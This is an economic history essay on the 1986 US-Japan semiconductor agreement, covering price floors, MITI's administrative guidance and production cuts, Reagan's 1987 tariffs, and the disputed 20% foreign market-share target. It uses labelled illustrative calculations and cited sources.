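A government that wants to limit the effect of another country's exports can ask that country to control prices, shipments or production. All three can make a chip more expensive, but each leaves different things uncontrolled.

| Instrument | What it fixes | What can still change | What officials must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price floor | The lowest price a company may charge | The number of chips customers buy | Prices and, if the floor follows costs, each company's accounts |
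| Voluntary export restraint | The quantity one country ships to another, at the importer's demand | Production for the home market and other countries | Shipments |
| Output cap | The quantity a company produces | The price and where the chips go | Production at each plant |

Irwin describes what followed the 1986 agreement as an "antidumping VER" (voluntary export restraint) because MITI limited exports to reach a target price. He considers this harder to run than an ordinary quota. Officials have to guess how many chips will produce the target price, and that number changes whenever demand does, whereas they can check a quota by counting chips.

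The SIA thought that chip prices could rise without sales falling. When MITI later asked Japanese companies to cut production, the association protested that it wanted them to charge more and had not asked them to sell less. Irwin finds this criticism baffling, since production cuts were a natural outcome of the agreement. He is right on the main point, because at a given level of demand customers buy fewer chips at a higher price. The SIA did have a narrower point, which is that a floor affects only the chips that would have sold for less, whereas a production cut can also hold back chips that customers would have bought above the floor.

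### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 20% learning rate and the 8% profit. In the example, all exporters are alike, so one company can represent the industry, and the floor applies wherever that company sells.

The company has made one million chips, and its unit cost has fallen to $3.00. It plans to sell another million this quarter at $2.40, the unit cost it will reach once cumulative output has doubled. Its unit cost averages about $2.65 over that second million, so it loses roughly $250,000. If the price then stays at $2.40, it earns about $550,000 on the next two million chips, because its costs keep falling. The plan makes sense even if no competitor leaves the market.

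Under an FMV, the company must charge at least $3.00 × 1.08, or $3.24, which is 35% more than it planned. Suppose that the elasticity of demand is 1.5, meaning that a 1% price increase reduces sales by about 1.5%. The company now sells

1,000,000 × (3.24 ÷ 2.40)^(−1.5) ≈ 638,000 chips,

or about 36% fewer than planned. It also learns more slowly. Its unit cost falls to about $2.56 by the end of the quarter rather than $2.40. If the Commerce Department uses this new cost, the next floor is about $2.76, and sales recover to roughly 809,000 with no change in demand. A cost-based floor therefore loosens as costs fall, although it does so later if the data are old.

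To compare the floor with a cap, hold the floor at $3.24 and set the cap at 638,000 chips, so that both have the same effect at first. Then let demand change:

| Change in demand | Price under the floor | Chips sold under the floor | Price under the cap | Chips sold under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 30% | $3.24 | 446,000 | $2.55 | 638,000 |
| No change | $3.24 | 638,000 | $3.24 | 638,000 |
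| Grows 30% | $3.24 | 829,000 | $3.86 | 638,000 |
| Grows 57% | $3.24 | 1,000,000 | $4.37 | 638,000 |

When demand grows by 30%, the company with a floor can sell 30% more chips at the same price. The company with a cap cannot make any more, so the price rises to $3.24 × 1.3^(2/3), or about $3.86. In a slump, the floor restricts output more than the cap does, because it stops the price from falling far enough to keep the plant busy.

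An export restraint of 638,000 chips would have the same effect on prices in the importing country as the cap. But the company could still make a million chips and sell the other 362,000 elsewhere, so it would keep learning at nearly the planned rate.

The 36% fall depends heavily on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5 the fall would be 14%, and with an elasticity of 3 it would be 59%. Over a few months, the fall may be closer to 14%. Irwin calculates that semiconductors made up 15% of the value of the American computer industry's output in 1986, so even a 35% rise in the price of every chip would have added only about 5% to the cost of a computer. Demand would respond more over a longer period, because computer makers could redesign their products or move production abroad.

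### When the floor stops mattering

A price floor binds when a company would otherwise charge less. In the last row of the table, customers want a million chips at $3.24, as many as the company had planned to make. If its plants cannot produce more than that, any further growth in demand raises the price above $3.24. The floor then has no effect, but a cap on output would still restrict production.

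The FMVs stopped constraining prices in 1987, when, according to Bartl, American DRAM prices rose far above them. During the DRAM shortage, Tech Monitor published a defence of the agreement, which argued that it had no impact on prices as long as imports sold above cost. This is true of the floor alone, but it ignores the production cuts that MITI had used to raise prices, which by then had also affected investment in new capacity. Rising demand can push prices above a floor within weeks, but building a postponed plant takes much longer.

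The FMVs also did not cover sales outside the United States. A company could comply with its FMV on American sales, run its plants at full capacity and sell the surplus in Japan, where, as the General Accounting Office noted, nobody controlled prices. Some firms avoided the floors in the American market too. In August 1986 Motorola agreed to buy unpackaged chips from Toshiba and assemble them in Malaysia, so that it could ship them to the United States without being subject to the FMVs.

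The American floor could therefore restrict total output only if something also kept the surplus out of other markets, and MITI did this by reducing supply. Prestowitz wrote that asking Japan's government to force up prices amounted to asking for "a government-led cartel", and that MITI had little choice. The production cuts were thus a foreseeable result of the price commitments, although the agreement set no level of output and was not designed to restrain it. The floors themselves restrained output only while they were above the price that companies would have charged anyway.

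## How MITI restrained its firms and the United States punished breaches

MITI could keep its promises on price only if Japanese companies sold fewer chips abroad, but it had no legal power to make a company cut output. It relied on administrative guidance, which consists of requests that are not legally binding but that companies have reasons to follow, such as needing the ministry's permits.

GATT's *Japan* (1988) gives the fullest account of these requests. It is the report of a panel that heard a European complaint and ruled against some of MITI's measures. Japan was defending the measures before the panel, so it had reason to play down their force. In April 1987, when it was trying to avoid American tariffs, Japan had described them to Washington in much stronger terms.

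MITI made many of its requests in person. The minister and the head of the ministry's Machinery and Information Industries Bureau met producers and exporters in September 1986 and in March and May 1987, and asked them to avoid dumping. Japan called this a "general appeal", but the officials also told companies what was likely to happen if they ignored it, and repeated the request to those that did. The minister called the March meeting as an emergency and summoned the chairman or president of each of the ten major chip companies.

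### Price reports and export licences

To know which companies to press, MITI required producers to report their costs periodically and exporters to report their prices. Exporters that had not made the chips themselves also had to declare where the chips came from, so MITI could trace a cheap chip back to its maker.

Failing to report, or reporting falsely, carried up to six months' penal servitude or a fine of up to ¥200,000. Even the maximum fine was small, equal to the price of about 650 chips. According to the price data that Japan gave the panel, a typical 256K DRAM exported to Europe sold for about ¥307 in January 1987. The penalties applied only to the reports, so a company could truthfully report a sale far below cost without breaking the law. MITI would then express its "concern" to the company.

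Japan insisted that there was no minimum export price. The European Community believed that MITI had set one for each product, and the United States had heard similar reports. MITI hardly needed a minimum, though, because it knew each company's costs and could complain about any price it disliked.

Export licences gave MITI more leverage. Japan already required licences for chip exports under the rules of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries and Japan kept strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. From November 1986 MITI also used the licence applications to review prices, and it issued a licence only after finishing both the strategic check and the price review. It monitored 16 markets, which took 97% of Japan's chip exports. MITI could not legally refuse a licence on the grounds that the price was too low, and Japan said it had never done so.

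MITI could delay export licences, however. At first only shipments worth more than ¥1 million needed a licence, and some exporters split their contracts into smaller consignments. In January 1987 MITI lowered the threshold to ¥50,000. At that month's export price, this cut the largest shipment that needed no licence from about 3,250 DRAMs to about 160. Applications nearly doubled. The panel found that the monitoring had delayed licences by up to three months, a long delay for a product whose price can fall by half in a year.

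Irwin writes that delays could "unexpectedly arise" for companies that resisted MITI. Japan attributed the delays to the large number of applications and to incomplete forms. It also suggested that some companies had cut production for their own commercial reasons and then blamed MITI for missed deliveries. Neither Irwin nor the panel documents a case of MITI holding up a particular company's licence as punishment. But Japan admitted that exporters seemed to have come to believe that low prices caused the delays. Japan called this a misunderstanding, but the belief gave companies a good reason to charge more. MITI did not separate the price review from the licence until November 1987.

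### Why companies kept selling

Companies easily evaded MITI's guidance for the first few months. Irwin reports that Texas Instruments' Japanese subsidiary was among the least cooperative, both in cutting output and in respecting the price floor on its American sales. Its parent still made DRAMs and stood to gain from higher prices, but a company in that position can still prefer that its rivals make the cuts.

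An invented example shows why. Ten identical companies each make a million chips a quarter and sell them for $2.00. Each additional chip costs $0.50 in materials and labour. Buyers cannot adjust much within a few months, so the elasticity of demand is 0.5. If all ten companies cut output by 10%, the price rises to $2.00 × 0.9^(−2), or about $2.47. If only nine cut output, the price still reaches about $2.42, and the tenth company has more chips to sell than the others. The table gives the tenth company's quarterly earnings after running costs.

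| The tenth company's choice | The other nine cut output | The other nine do not |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts output by 10% | $1.77 million | $1.39 million |
| Keeps making a million chips | $1.92 million | $1.50 million |

The tenth company earns more by not cutting, whatever the others do. But if none of the ten cuts, each earns $1.50 million instead of the $1.77 million it could have earned. The incentive not to cut is even stronger than the table shows, because making more chips also lowers the company's future costs through the learning curve.

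Companies that compete in the same market every quarter can sometimes escape this trap. Each holds back because it expects the others to notice cheating and respond. This requires them to detect cheating, which is hard when prices are in private contracts. MITI could see those prices because companies had to report to it. Japan told the GATT panel that monitoring helped to "stamp out suspicion" that others were cheating. It also conceded that if manufacturers pursued their own profits and ignored MITI, "the whole dumping prevention mechanism would collapse".

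Late 1986 gives a fair indication of how companies behaved under light pressure. The panel noted that between September 1986 and January 1987 companies had been ready to meet what MITI later called "false demand", presumably orders from brokers who intended to resell the chips abroad.

### The grey market

These brokers worked in the grey market, outside the manufacturers' authorised sales channels. By Japan's own account, the American price floors had helped to create their business. When the floors pushed up American prices in the summer of 1986, Japanese companies exported less to the United States and had more chips to sell at home, where prices fell rapidly. American buyers looked for cheaper supplies, mainly in South East Asia, where brokers resold chips they had bought in Japan. Because Japan had no price floor, this could happen without any manufacturer breaking a promise.

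Some chips then reached the United States illegally. Irwin repeats "colorful" stories of traders who bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them across the border. A car boot supposedly held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 per chip would bring in $50,000 a trip before expenses.

The price gap was large enough to make smuggling profitable in the autumn of 1986, but perhaps not for long after. According to Dataquest, a market research firm whose prices the United States gave the panel, a 256K DRAM cost $1.88 in Europe at the end of September, when the first price floors had roughly doubled the American price. By late December the European price was $2.30, slightly above the $2.20 that Irwin gives for the United States. At those prices, smuggling would have made sense only if chips were much cheaper in Asia than in Europe.

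The General Accounting Office heard in early 1987 that the grey market was growing but found no reliable data on its size. It thought the incentive to use it was strong because companies had not substantially reduced production when demand weakened.

### The production cuts

Checking export prices did little about chips that brokers had already bought cheaply in Japan. MITI therefore turned to limiting output, because making fewer chips would raise chip prices in Japan and leave brokers with less to buy.

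MITI restrained production through a quarterly forecast of supply and demand. It sent questionnaires to chip makers and major users, then submitted a draft to a committee of producers, users, academics and other experts. It published the final forecast and told manufacturers that their production should reflect "real demand". Japan said that the government did not divide the total between companies, and that it would have been illegal for them to agree on volumes among themselves. But the published total gave every company the same idea of how much the industry should make, without their having to meet and agree on it.

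In February 1987 MITI revised its forecast and asked companies to produce less. Irwin puts the requested cut at 10%, but the position paper that Japan gave Washington that April says MITI guided companies to produce 23% less in the first quarter of 1987 than in the last quarter of 1986, and then 32% less in the second quarter. The two accounts may use different baselines (Irwin's 10% could be a cut from MITI's earlier forecast, for example), but neither source explains the difference.

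The 23% figure is what MITI requested, and companies probably did not cut production by that much. The request came well into the quarter, so if companies had kept to the old rate until mid-February, they would have had to produce 46% less than that rate for the remaining six weeks. The General Accounting Office's finding that production had not fallen substantially is also evidence against a cut of that size. Japan also had a reason to present the largest number it could, because it wrote the paper days before the tariffs were due.

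By the autumn Japan was telling the panel that production controls did not exist and that its monitoring was "mere watching". That is hard to reconcile with the April paper, which says that Japan "exercised administrative guidance to achieve production cutbacks" and refers to "recently-ordered" cuts. Japan could truthfully say that the cuts were not legally binding, but it could hardly deny having asked for them.

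MITI flatly denied setting limits on output, but two large producers said they followed its guidance. Tech Monitor reported that Toshiba had confirmed that MITI quotas governed its output of 1M DRAMs, and that it was making 50% fewer than it had planned for 1987. Hitachi acknowledged following the ministry's guidelines. Toshiba's statement is not conclusive, because a company that is short of chips would prefer that its customers blame the government. Tech Monitor suspected Toshiba of creating the shortage in response to American threats against the company.

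### How Washington judged compliance

The Commerce Department audited only chips sold in the United States. MITI monitored sales elsewhere, so the US government depended on the Japanese government for evidence of Japan's compliance. In early 1987, Japan offered to share its data on third-country sales if the United States did the same.

The Commerce Department and American chip companies also collected their own data on prices in third countries and compared them with the full cost of production. According to a White House fact sheet, which Canada quoted to the panel, Japanese DRAMs were selling in those markets at an average of 59.4% of fair value at the end of February 1987, and EPROMs at 63.6%.

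These figures were less precise than they looked. Fair value included a profit, so a company selling at 90% of it might not have been losing money. But no plausible profit margin could explain a 40% gap, so many of these chips must have sold below their full average cost.

Japanese officials denied any dumping in third countries. In March 1987, according to Irwin, the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of the Japanese company Oki Electric into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below the official minimum prices. The Trade Representative's officials then presented the invoices to the Japanese negotiators. The invoices were good evidence against the denial because they documented actual sales below the minimum, but they were much weaker evidence of how common such sales were, since the agency had sought out a seller. Oki had also not signed any promise to observe the minimum prices in Hong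 Kong.

### The 60-day warning and the tariffs

In October 1986, less than two months after the signing, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained about third-country dumping and proposed retaliation. MITI responded with a directive urging companies to stop, but prices in those markets stayed low. By the end of January 1987, the administration had given Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement. The White House based its figures on prices at the end of February, so that month's production cuts had very little time to affect them.

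Officials who had opposed the agreement now supported enforcing it. Irwin explains that they feared losing credibility with Congress, which might react badly to another failed deal with Japan. On 19 March the Senate voted 93–0 for a non-binding resolution calling on the administration to enforce the agreement, although preparations for tariffs had already begun. The General Accounting Office found the chip industry and its customers almost unanimous that "a deal's a deal", including companies that disliked the agreement, but they asked that any sanctions spare American users.

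Reagan announced the tariffs on 27 March. In his statement (Reagan Library 1987), he said dumping had continued despite monthly consultations, and American companies' access to the Japanese market had not improved since the autumn. He also welcomed steps Japan had taken "in recent days" and gave them as his reason for not ending the agreement. In the formal determination he signed on 17 April, Reagan called Japan's efforts on both prices and access "inadequate".

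The 100% tariffs took effect the same day on laptop and desktop computers, televisions and power tools worth $300 million a year. The Commerce Department had earlier suggested a figure of $1 billion. The administration attributed $135 million of the $300 million to harm from third-country dumping and $165 million to the lack of progress on market access.

The list left out memory chips, which spared American computer makers. The administration instead picked other goods made by the big chip companies, such as NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi and Matsushita. Reagan said that day that American or other foreign producers could supply all of them (Reagan Library, 1987). Irwin makes an exception for laptops, which had no close substitutes.

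In the proclamation imposing the duties, Reagan (1987) let the Trade Representative suspend or end them by publishing a notice. The administration could therefore reward partial compliance quickly, and it did so on 8 June, as the G7 summit opened.

Reagan lifted $51 million of the tariffs and called this "strictly proportional to progress to date". The figures in his statement, another from the Reagan Library (1987), bear this out. DRAMs accounted for 60% of the dumping sanctions, or $81 million. Their average price in third countries had risen from 59% to 85% of fair value, which closed 26 of the 41 percentage points that separated them from full compliance:

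$81 million × 26 ÷ 41 ≈ $51 million

The date was probably chosen for diplomatic reasons, as Irwin suggests, but a formula set the amount. On 4 November Reagan announced that third-country dumping had ceased for both kinds of chip and that he would remove the other $84 million in sanctions. The $165 million in sanctions over market access remained until the governments signed a new agreement in 1991.

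### Whether the tariffs made the guidance work

Reagan had no doubt that the tariffs worked. He said in his November statement (Reagan Library, 1987) that the United States had used retaliation "to bring about compliance". Irwin largely agrees, writing that the tariffs convinced Japanese companies to follow MITI's directives more closely.

The timing of price changes offers some support. The Dataquest figures give contract prices in Europe, one of the third-country markets that MITI was supposed to be monitoring:

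| Date in 1987 | 256K DRAM | 256K EPROM | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | $1.90 | $3.75 | MITI asks for production cuts that month |
| 6 April | $1.90 | $3.75 | Reagan announces tariffs on 27 March |
| 20 April | $2.15 | $3.75 | Tariffs take effect on 17 April |
| 18 May | $2.15 | $5.00 | MITI meets producers again that month |
| 15 June | $2.50 | $5.10 | Reagan lifts $51 million of the tariffs on 8 June |
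| 5 October | $2.75 | $5.10 | |

The DRAM price did not move for two months after MITI's request, then rose 32% in the ten weeks after 6 April. The EPROM price rose by a third in May. This is roughly what one would expect if companies ignored the ministry until the tariffs hit them.

However, other explanations fit the same dates. A production cut takes time to affect prices, because companies have stocks to sell and chips already in process, so the February request alone could have raised prices in April. MITI had also asked in March for deeper cuts in the second quarter. Demand was recovering, which would have raised prices even if companies had ignored both requests. The yen was also rising against the dollar, so a Japanese exporter had to charge more dollars to earn the same number of yen. Japan's data on export prices to Europe, which are in yen, show no clear rise in DRAM prices between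 September 1986 and August 1987.

The administration's compliance figures have a similar weakness. If fair value had stayed the same, the average price would have had to rise 44% to go from 59% to 85% of fair value. By mid-May the European price had risen only 13% from its February level. Prices may have risen faster in Asia, but falling production costs would also have lowered fair value. Some of the improvement in compliance may therefore have come from companies' costs falling as they gained production experience, not from any change in their behaviour.

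The tariffs also did little to reduce an individual company's incentive to cheat. They applied to the listed Japanese goods whichever company made them, and the administration judged compliance by average prices, so a company that stopped selling cheaply would still pay until its rivals stopped too. The tariffs probably worked more by giving MITI leverage over the companies than by changing each company's incentives. The ministry could now point to a large and visible cost that uncooperative companies were imposing on the others, and it could use the price reports to identify them.

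The sanctions for market access used the same duties against the same companies, yet in November Reagan still found too little progress to lift any of them. Higher export prices were profitable for Japanese chip makers once all of them complied, and prices were already rising. Buying more chips from foreign rivals offered them no such reward. This suggests that the tariffs helped companies do something in their common interest, but had much less power to make them act against it.

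The threat of tariffs seems to have done more to bring about the production cuts than the tariffs themselves. MITI asked for cuts within weeks of the 60-day warning, and Japan said in its position paper that it went beyond its obligations partly to show willingness to cooperate. MITI wanted the industry to coordinate its way out of the slump, so it might have asked for cuts even without American pressure, but they would probably have come later and been smaller.

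Edward Hudgins of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought success would be worse than failure. The foundation's *U.S.-Japan Trade War* (1987) calls the tariffs "no more than a sanction to enforce the cartel". He argued that private cartels usually fail because some supplier undercuts the others, but that governments can punish suppliers that do. He also warned that enforcement would strengthen MITI, which he thought resisted opening Japan's market, and so make the other half of the agreement harder to achieve. The November result is consistent with his warning, though seven months gave companies little time to change suppliers.

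### The objection to the production cuts

The SIA had wanted higher prices without production cuts. In September 1987 its president, Andrew Procassini, accused MITI of "creating shortages through production controls". A report that the association sent to Reagan that month blamed the same controls for "artificially high prices and short supply" for American users. Micron, which made little except DRAMs, had instead argued that a 10% cut was too small.

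Prestowitz replied to such criticism that the cuts followed from what the United States had asked for. He called it "the supreme irony" that American free-traders had asked Japan to cartelise an industry.

American officials had wanted less production. The United States told the GATT panel that it aimed to end below-cost sales in the short term and, more fundamentally, to eliminate excess capacity. It also said that the quantity exported was "irrelevant" and that it had warned Japan against any system except one based on each company's costs. It added that Japan's chip exports had risen significantly since the agreement. However, they might have risen faster without the guidance.

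The objection was stronger in September than it would have been in February. Early in the year, when there was a glut, cutting output was the obvious way to raise prices to the agreed level. By autumn prices had recovered and buyers were struggling to get chips, so further restraint was no longer needed to prevent dumping. Prestowitz's reply explains why MITI began the cuts but does not justify continuing them.

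Companies had their own reasons for caution. In December 1987, *Japanese rein in chip output*, in the New Zealand newspaper The Press (1987), attributed their restraint partly to greater awareness that the chip market goes through booms and slumps. It quoted the Japanese producers' association advising companies to base new plants and production on "careful, well-founded projections of the world demand". MITI had been telling them much the same since February. By December, Reagan had accepted Japan's assurance that it placed no restrictions on production, and Tech Monitor reported that MITI was asking manufacturers to make more 1M chips.

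## The 20 percent market-share target

The agreement covered Japanese companies' purchases of foreign chips as well as the prices they charged for their own. In a confidential side letter, Japan's government endorsed an expectation that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years, up from 8.5% in mid-1986. The two governments then disagreed for years about whether Japan had promised this.

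The economist Jagdish Bhagwati called such targets "voluntary import expansions", because they are the import counterpart of voluntary export restraints. When a government abolishes an import quota, it changes one of its own rules, and sales then depend on what customers want. With a market-share target, the governments choose the result first, and the importing government has to get private companies to deliver it. Japan had lifted its formal restrictions in 1975, so American negotiators had no quota to ask it to remove.

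The foreign share also depends on the size of the market. Suppose Japanese buyers spend ¥100 on chips and ¥8.50 of it goes to foreign companies. If total spending stays the same, foreign sales must rise to ¥20 to reach 20%, and Japanese producers lose ¥11.50 in sales. If Japanese producers keep all their sales, foreign sales must rise to about ¥22.90. The share would also reach 20% if foreign sales stayed at ¥8.50 and the whole market shrank to ¥42.50, so a country can in principle meet the target without buying more foreign chips.

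### Where the figure came from

Bartl traces the 20% figure to a study by the consultants Finan and Associates, which estimated that American companies would hold 24% to 40% of the Japanese market if there were no barriers. The SIA wanted a target written into the agreement. According to Irwin, MITI reportedly offered to have Japan's five largest chip users buy 20% of their chips from American suppliers by 1990, but this would have raised the American share of the whole market to only about 13%.

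In Tokyo on 28 May 1986, US Trade Representative Yeutter explicitly asked MITI's minister for a 20% market share. Prestowitz later said that American officials could never ask for 20% because requesting a market share went against their own free-trade principles, so the Japanese would suggest a number and the two sides would get into "winking and nodding across the table". Irwin corrects him by citing Yeutter's request. Lower-level officials could not ask for something so sensitive, but a cabinet member could.

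### What the letter commits Japan to

In *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), Japan's government "recognizes the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that foreign companies' sales will grow to "at least slightly above 20 percent" of the market in five years. The government "considers that this can be realized and welcomes its realization".

The expectation belongs to the American industry. Japan acknowledges it, considers it achievable and would welcome its fulfilment, but does not promise to bring it about. According to the next sentence, success depends on competitive factors, the foreign companies' sales efforts, the Japanese users' purchasing efforts and the efforts of both governments. Japan could therefore blame a shortfall on the American companies' sales efforts. Japan's one undertaking is in the following paragraph, which says it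 "will encourage" Japanese users to buy more foreign chips and will support foreign sales through a new organisation and long-term business relationships. Much of this was already in the public text.

The letter defines foreign sales by who owns the seller, so chips that Texas Instruments made in Japan would count, as would sales by European and Korean companies. Bartl explains that the governments specified a foreign share, rather than an American one, to avoid conflict with GATT's most-favoured-nation rule, which forbids a country to favour one member's goods over another's. The GATT panel found no violation of that rule, but European producers still suspected discrimination. In 1992, when they had less than 1% of the Japanese market, they demanded a 5% target for themselves, roughly their share of markets outside Europe and Japan.

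### A commitment or a forecast

The United States said Japan had guaranteed the 20% share, while Japan said it had agreed only to support the American goal. Members of Congress generally took the American view. At a hearing in March 1991, recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Renewal of the United States-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (1991), Senator Max Baucus said Japan had "failed to live up to its commitments". Senator Charles Grassley treated a 13% share as about two-thirds of what Japan had agreed to.

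The negotiations give this view some support. Yeutter had asked for 20%, sanctions were possible if the talks failed, and Japan then signed a letter containing that figure and a five-year period. American negotiators would have been unlikely to give up a Section 301 case in return for a forecast.

Japan has the better argument on the wording, because the negotiators could easily have written "Japan will ensure" if both sides had agreed to it. Irwin calls the language ambiguous. Even on Japan's reading, MITI had promised to encourage purchases, so doing nothing would have broken the agreement. The fairest test of compliance was therefore how hard MITI tried to encourage them.

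Washington judged Japan mainly by the foreign share of its chip market. To rise steadily from 8.5% to 20% over five years, the share needed to gain nearly 0.6 percentage points a quarter. By the first quarter of 1987 it had gained only half a point, reaching 9.0%. The administration was preparing sanctions before it had that figure. Japan was behind schedule, but with more than four years left, this was weak evidence that it would miss the target.

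### Who gained from secrecy

The United States left the letter out when it sent the arrangement to GATT in October 1986. Keeping it secret let both governments deny that they had divided up a market. This mattered to the Reagan administration, which had rejected import targets for Japan the year before, and to MITI, which had to deal with resentful companies at home. Bartl cites Prestowitz's view that the Japanese favoured side letters for making concessions while publicly denying them, and that the letters helped MITI keep control of the industry.

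The letter was never a well-kept secret, since the *Financial Times* had published part of it before the negotiations ended. But it stayed officially confidential, and the Trade Representative's office withheld it even from other US agencies. Those agencies became suspicious, especially once the administration used market access as a ground for sanctions.

In Irwin's account, secrecy hurt the United States more than Japan. Japan could deny that it had made an explicit commitment, and the United States could not publish the letter it was accusing Japan of violating. But Japan could not quote the letter's conditions, which were its best defence, without admitting that the letter existed. The newsletter *Inside U.S. Trade* printed the full text in November 1988.

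### Measuring the foreign share

The 1986 agreement gave no formula for calculating the share, so each government used one that suited it. Around 1991, the American formula gave about 13% and the Japanese formula about 16%. A later Japanese formula included chips that American companies made in Japan for their own use and chips that Japanese companies made under American brands.

The 11% American share in the SIA's original complaint had a similar problem, because it was measured against a market that included chips Japanese companies made for themselves. In *Market Opening or Corporate Welfare?*, a paper for the Cato Institute, Latham (1996) argues that the Americans already had about 20% if this captive production is excluded. Irwin gives a similar figure for the foreign share. These figures seem too high, because Irwin puts captive production at 25% of Japanese consumption, and excluding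 that raises an 11% share to only about 15%. Still, a difference of four points is large when the target is 20%.

These are the American figures:

| Period | Foreign share of the Japanese market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 1986 | 8.5% | Irwin |
| First quarter of 1987 | 9.0% | Irwin |
| Third quarter of 1989 | 13.6% | Irwin |
| First quarter of 1991 | 13.4% | Irwin |
| Fourth quarter of 1991 | 14.4% (new formula) | Bartl |
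| Fourth quarter of 1992 | 20.2% | Irwin |
| Mid-1993 | about 18% | Irwin |
| Whole of 1995 | 25.4% | Latham |

### The 1991 wording

The foreign share of Japan's chip market was well short of 20% when the first agreement expired. The SIA and the large American computer makers had jointly proposed extending the deadline to the end of 1992. The main question in the talks was whether to move the target from the side letter into the agreement itself. Japan resisted but eventually agreed in return for the removal of the remaining $165 million in sanctions.

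The new text repeats the old formula. Japan "recognizes" that the American industry expects more than 20% by the end of 1992, considers this achievable, and welcomes it. The governments added that these statements are "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". This wording protected Japan from a commitment to any minimum share, and presumably suited American companies too, because they did not want to be capped at 20%.

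The Heritage Foundation argued in *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* that this sentence should have settled the matter, but the American side did not change its behavior. The SIA's chairman, Wilfred Corrigan, welcomed the text as public recognition that the share would rise to "a minimum of 20 percent", and in March 1992 he warned of "dire things" if it did not. When the share slipped to about 18% in 1993, Trade Representative Mickey Kantor called for emergency talks. According to Latham, he cited "serious concerns regarding Japan's commitment".

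### Whether the target raised the share

MITI pressured chip buyers. It surveyed companies' purchasing plans, and Bartl reports that by April 1992, 83 major chip users had submitted plans describing which chips they needed and how they bought them. By mid-1989 the five largest electronics companies were already buying 20% of their chips from foreign suppliers, but their many subcontractors were harder for MITI to reach.

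The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan attributes the result solely to Japanese users' "painful procurement efforts". It describes a car company's buyer complaining that he had to buy foreign chips because the government had asked, even if he might throw them into the ocean. The account is an aggrieved industry's recollection, and the same page wrongly places the 1986 negotiators in the 1991 talks. But it suggests that at least one large customer was buying for political reasons.

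The timing also suggests that the target helped raise the share. Under the new formula, the share rose 5.8 points in 1992, almost as much as in the previous five years combined. That year, both the SIA and Bartl had doubted that Japan would meet the deadline. The share fell after the deadline, as one would expect if some buyers had hurried their orders.

Irwin says that weakness in the Japanese economy helped push the share over 20%. A recession could do this by shrinking the market for Japanese chips. But if foreign sales had stayed the same, the total market would have had to shrink by about 29% in a year for the share to rise from 14.4% to 20.2%. A drop that large is unlikely, because *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry* (Parsons, 1999) shows that the combined chip output of NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu fell by less than 2% in value between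 1991 and 1992. These figures include exports, so they do not measure the Japanese market directly.

The same four companies cut their investment in chip plants by 31%. Parsons notes that a fall in investment around this time roughly fits the theory that Japanese producers would reduce capacity to make room for foreign chips. The fall is weak evidence that the target had an effect, since a recession would also reduce investment. Fujitsu accounted for about three-quarters of the cut, and NEC increased its investment. Parsons concludes that it is hard to tell whether government intervention or changing market conditions produced the 20% share.

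Another explanation is that Japan began to need more of the chips that Americans made best. Suppose, for illustration, that processors make up 10% of the market and foreign companies have 60% of processor sales but only 5% of everything else. Their overall share is 10.5%. If processors grow to 20% of the market, that share rises to 16%, even though no buyer is more willing to choose a foreign chip. The share would also reach 16% if processors stayed at 10% of the market and foreign companies raised their shares to 70% of processors and 10% of the rest.

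Kenneth Flamm's evidence favours the second pattern. According to Hart's review in Issues in Science and Technology, Flamm found that American sales improved across all device types. Sales figures from Fred Bergsten and Marcus Noland (1993), which Irwin cites, also give little support to explanations based on a shift in demand or the success of particular products such as Intel's 486 processor.

Latham's product-mix explanation is stronger for later years. Consumer electronics fell from 42.5% of Japanese chip demand in 1991 to 34.6% in 1994 as personal computers boomed, and American companies came to hold more than 77% of Japan's microprocessor market. These changes could explain much of the rise in the foreign share to 25.4% in 1995, well above the 20% target.

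Gains across all devices rule out product mix as the main cause of the earlier rise, but they do not prove that the target worked. American chips may have improved, perhaps with help from Sematech, the research consortium funded by the US government and industry. American companies also tried harder to sell in Japan, opening 60 sales, development and testing centres there and forming joint ventures with Japanese companies. Bartl thinks the agreement gave them the confidence to make these investments. If so, their efforts were partly an effect of the target.

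Even the target's critics accept that it had some effect, which may be the best evidence that it did. Irwin thinks MITI's pressure and the larger American presence in Japan probably explain the gradual increase in market share, and Latham has "no doubt" that the pressure accounted for some of it. The target probably mattered most in 1992 and much less after 1993.

### The case for and against targets

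Supporters of targets argued that an informal barrier leaves no rule to repeal, so outsiders can check only the results. Baucus told the Senate Finance Committee hearing that without an objective measure, Japan would still be insisting that its market was entirely open. The American industry had told him that its progress was almost entirely due to the target, though the industry was not a neutral judge. Laura Tyson, an economist who later chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, defended hard bargaining over foreign markets in her book *Who's Bashing Whom?* Hart thinks Flamm's findings support her on this point, even though Flamm considered the agreement a mistake overall.

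The SIA also presented the target as temporary. In 1990 it said that once foreign companies had 20%, their share would settle "without further government targets". But after they reached 20%, the association refused to give up targets, and some in the industry suggested a higher one.

Critics doubted that a low market share proved anything about trade barriers. Latham points out that in 1995 Japanese companies had 39.5% of world chip sales but only 20.2% of the European market, so by American logic Japan could have brought a case against Europe. The objection is fair, but the gap that the SIA complained of was much wider. In 1984, American companies' share of the European market was five times their share of the Japanese market. Irwin notes that even before 1986, companies such as Sony that did not make most of their own chips bought over 20% of them from American suppliers. The obstacle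 may therefore have been that large Japanese electronics companies preferred their own chips, as IBM did.

A second criticism is that a fixed share weakens competition. If foreign companies must have a fifth of the market, a Japanese producer that wins more orders by cutting its price makes the target harder to reach. It therefore has less reason to cut prices, which lets foreign companies charge more. Parsons cites a model in which both sides' prices and profits can rise for this reason. Latham also says that the agreement reduced competition by reserving 20% of the market for foreigners. The target may have had this effect around 1992, but it could hardly have been protecting foreign companies by the end of 1995, when they had 29.6% of the market.

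### Easy to sign, hard to enforce

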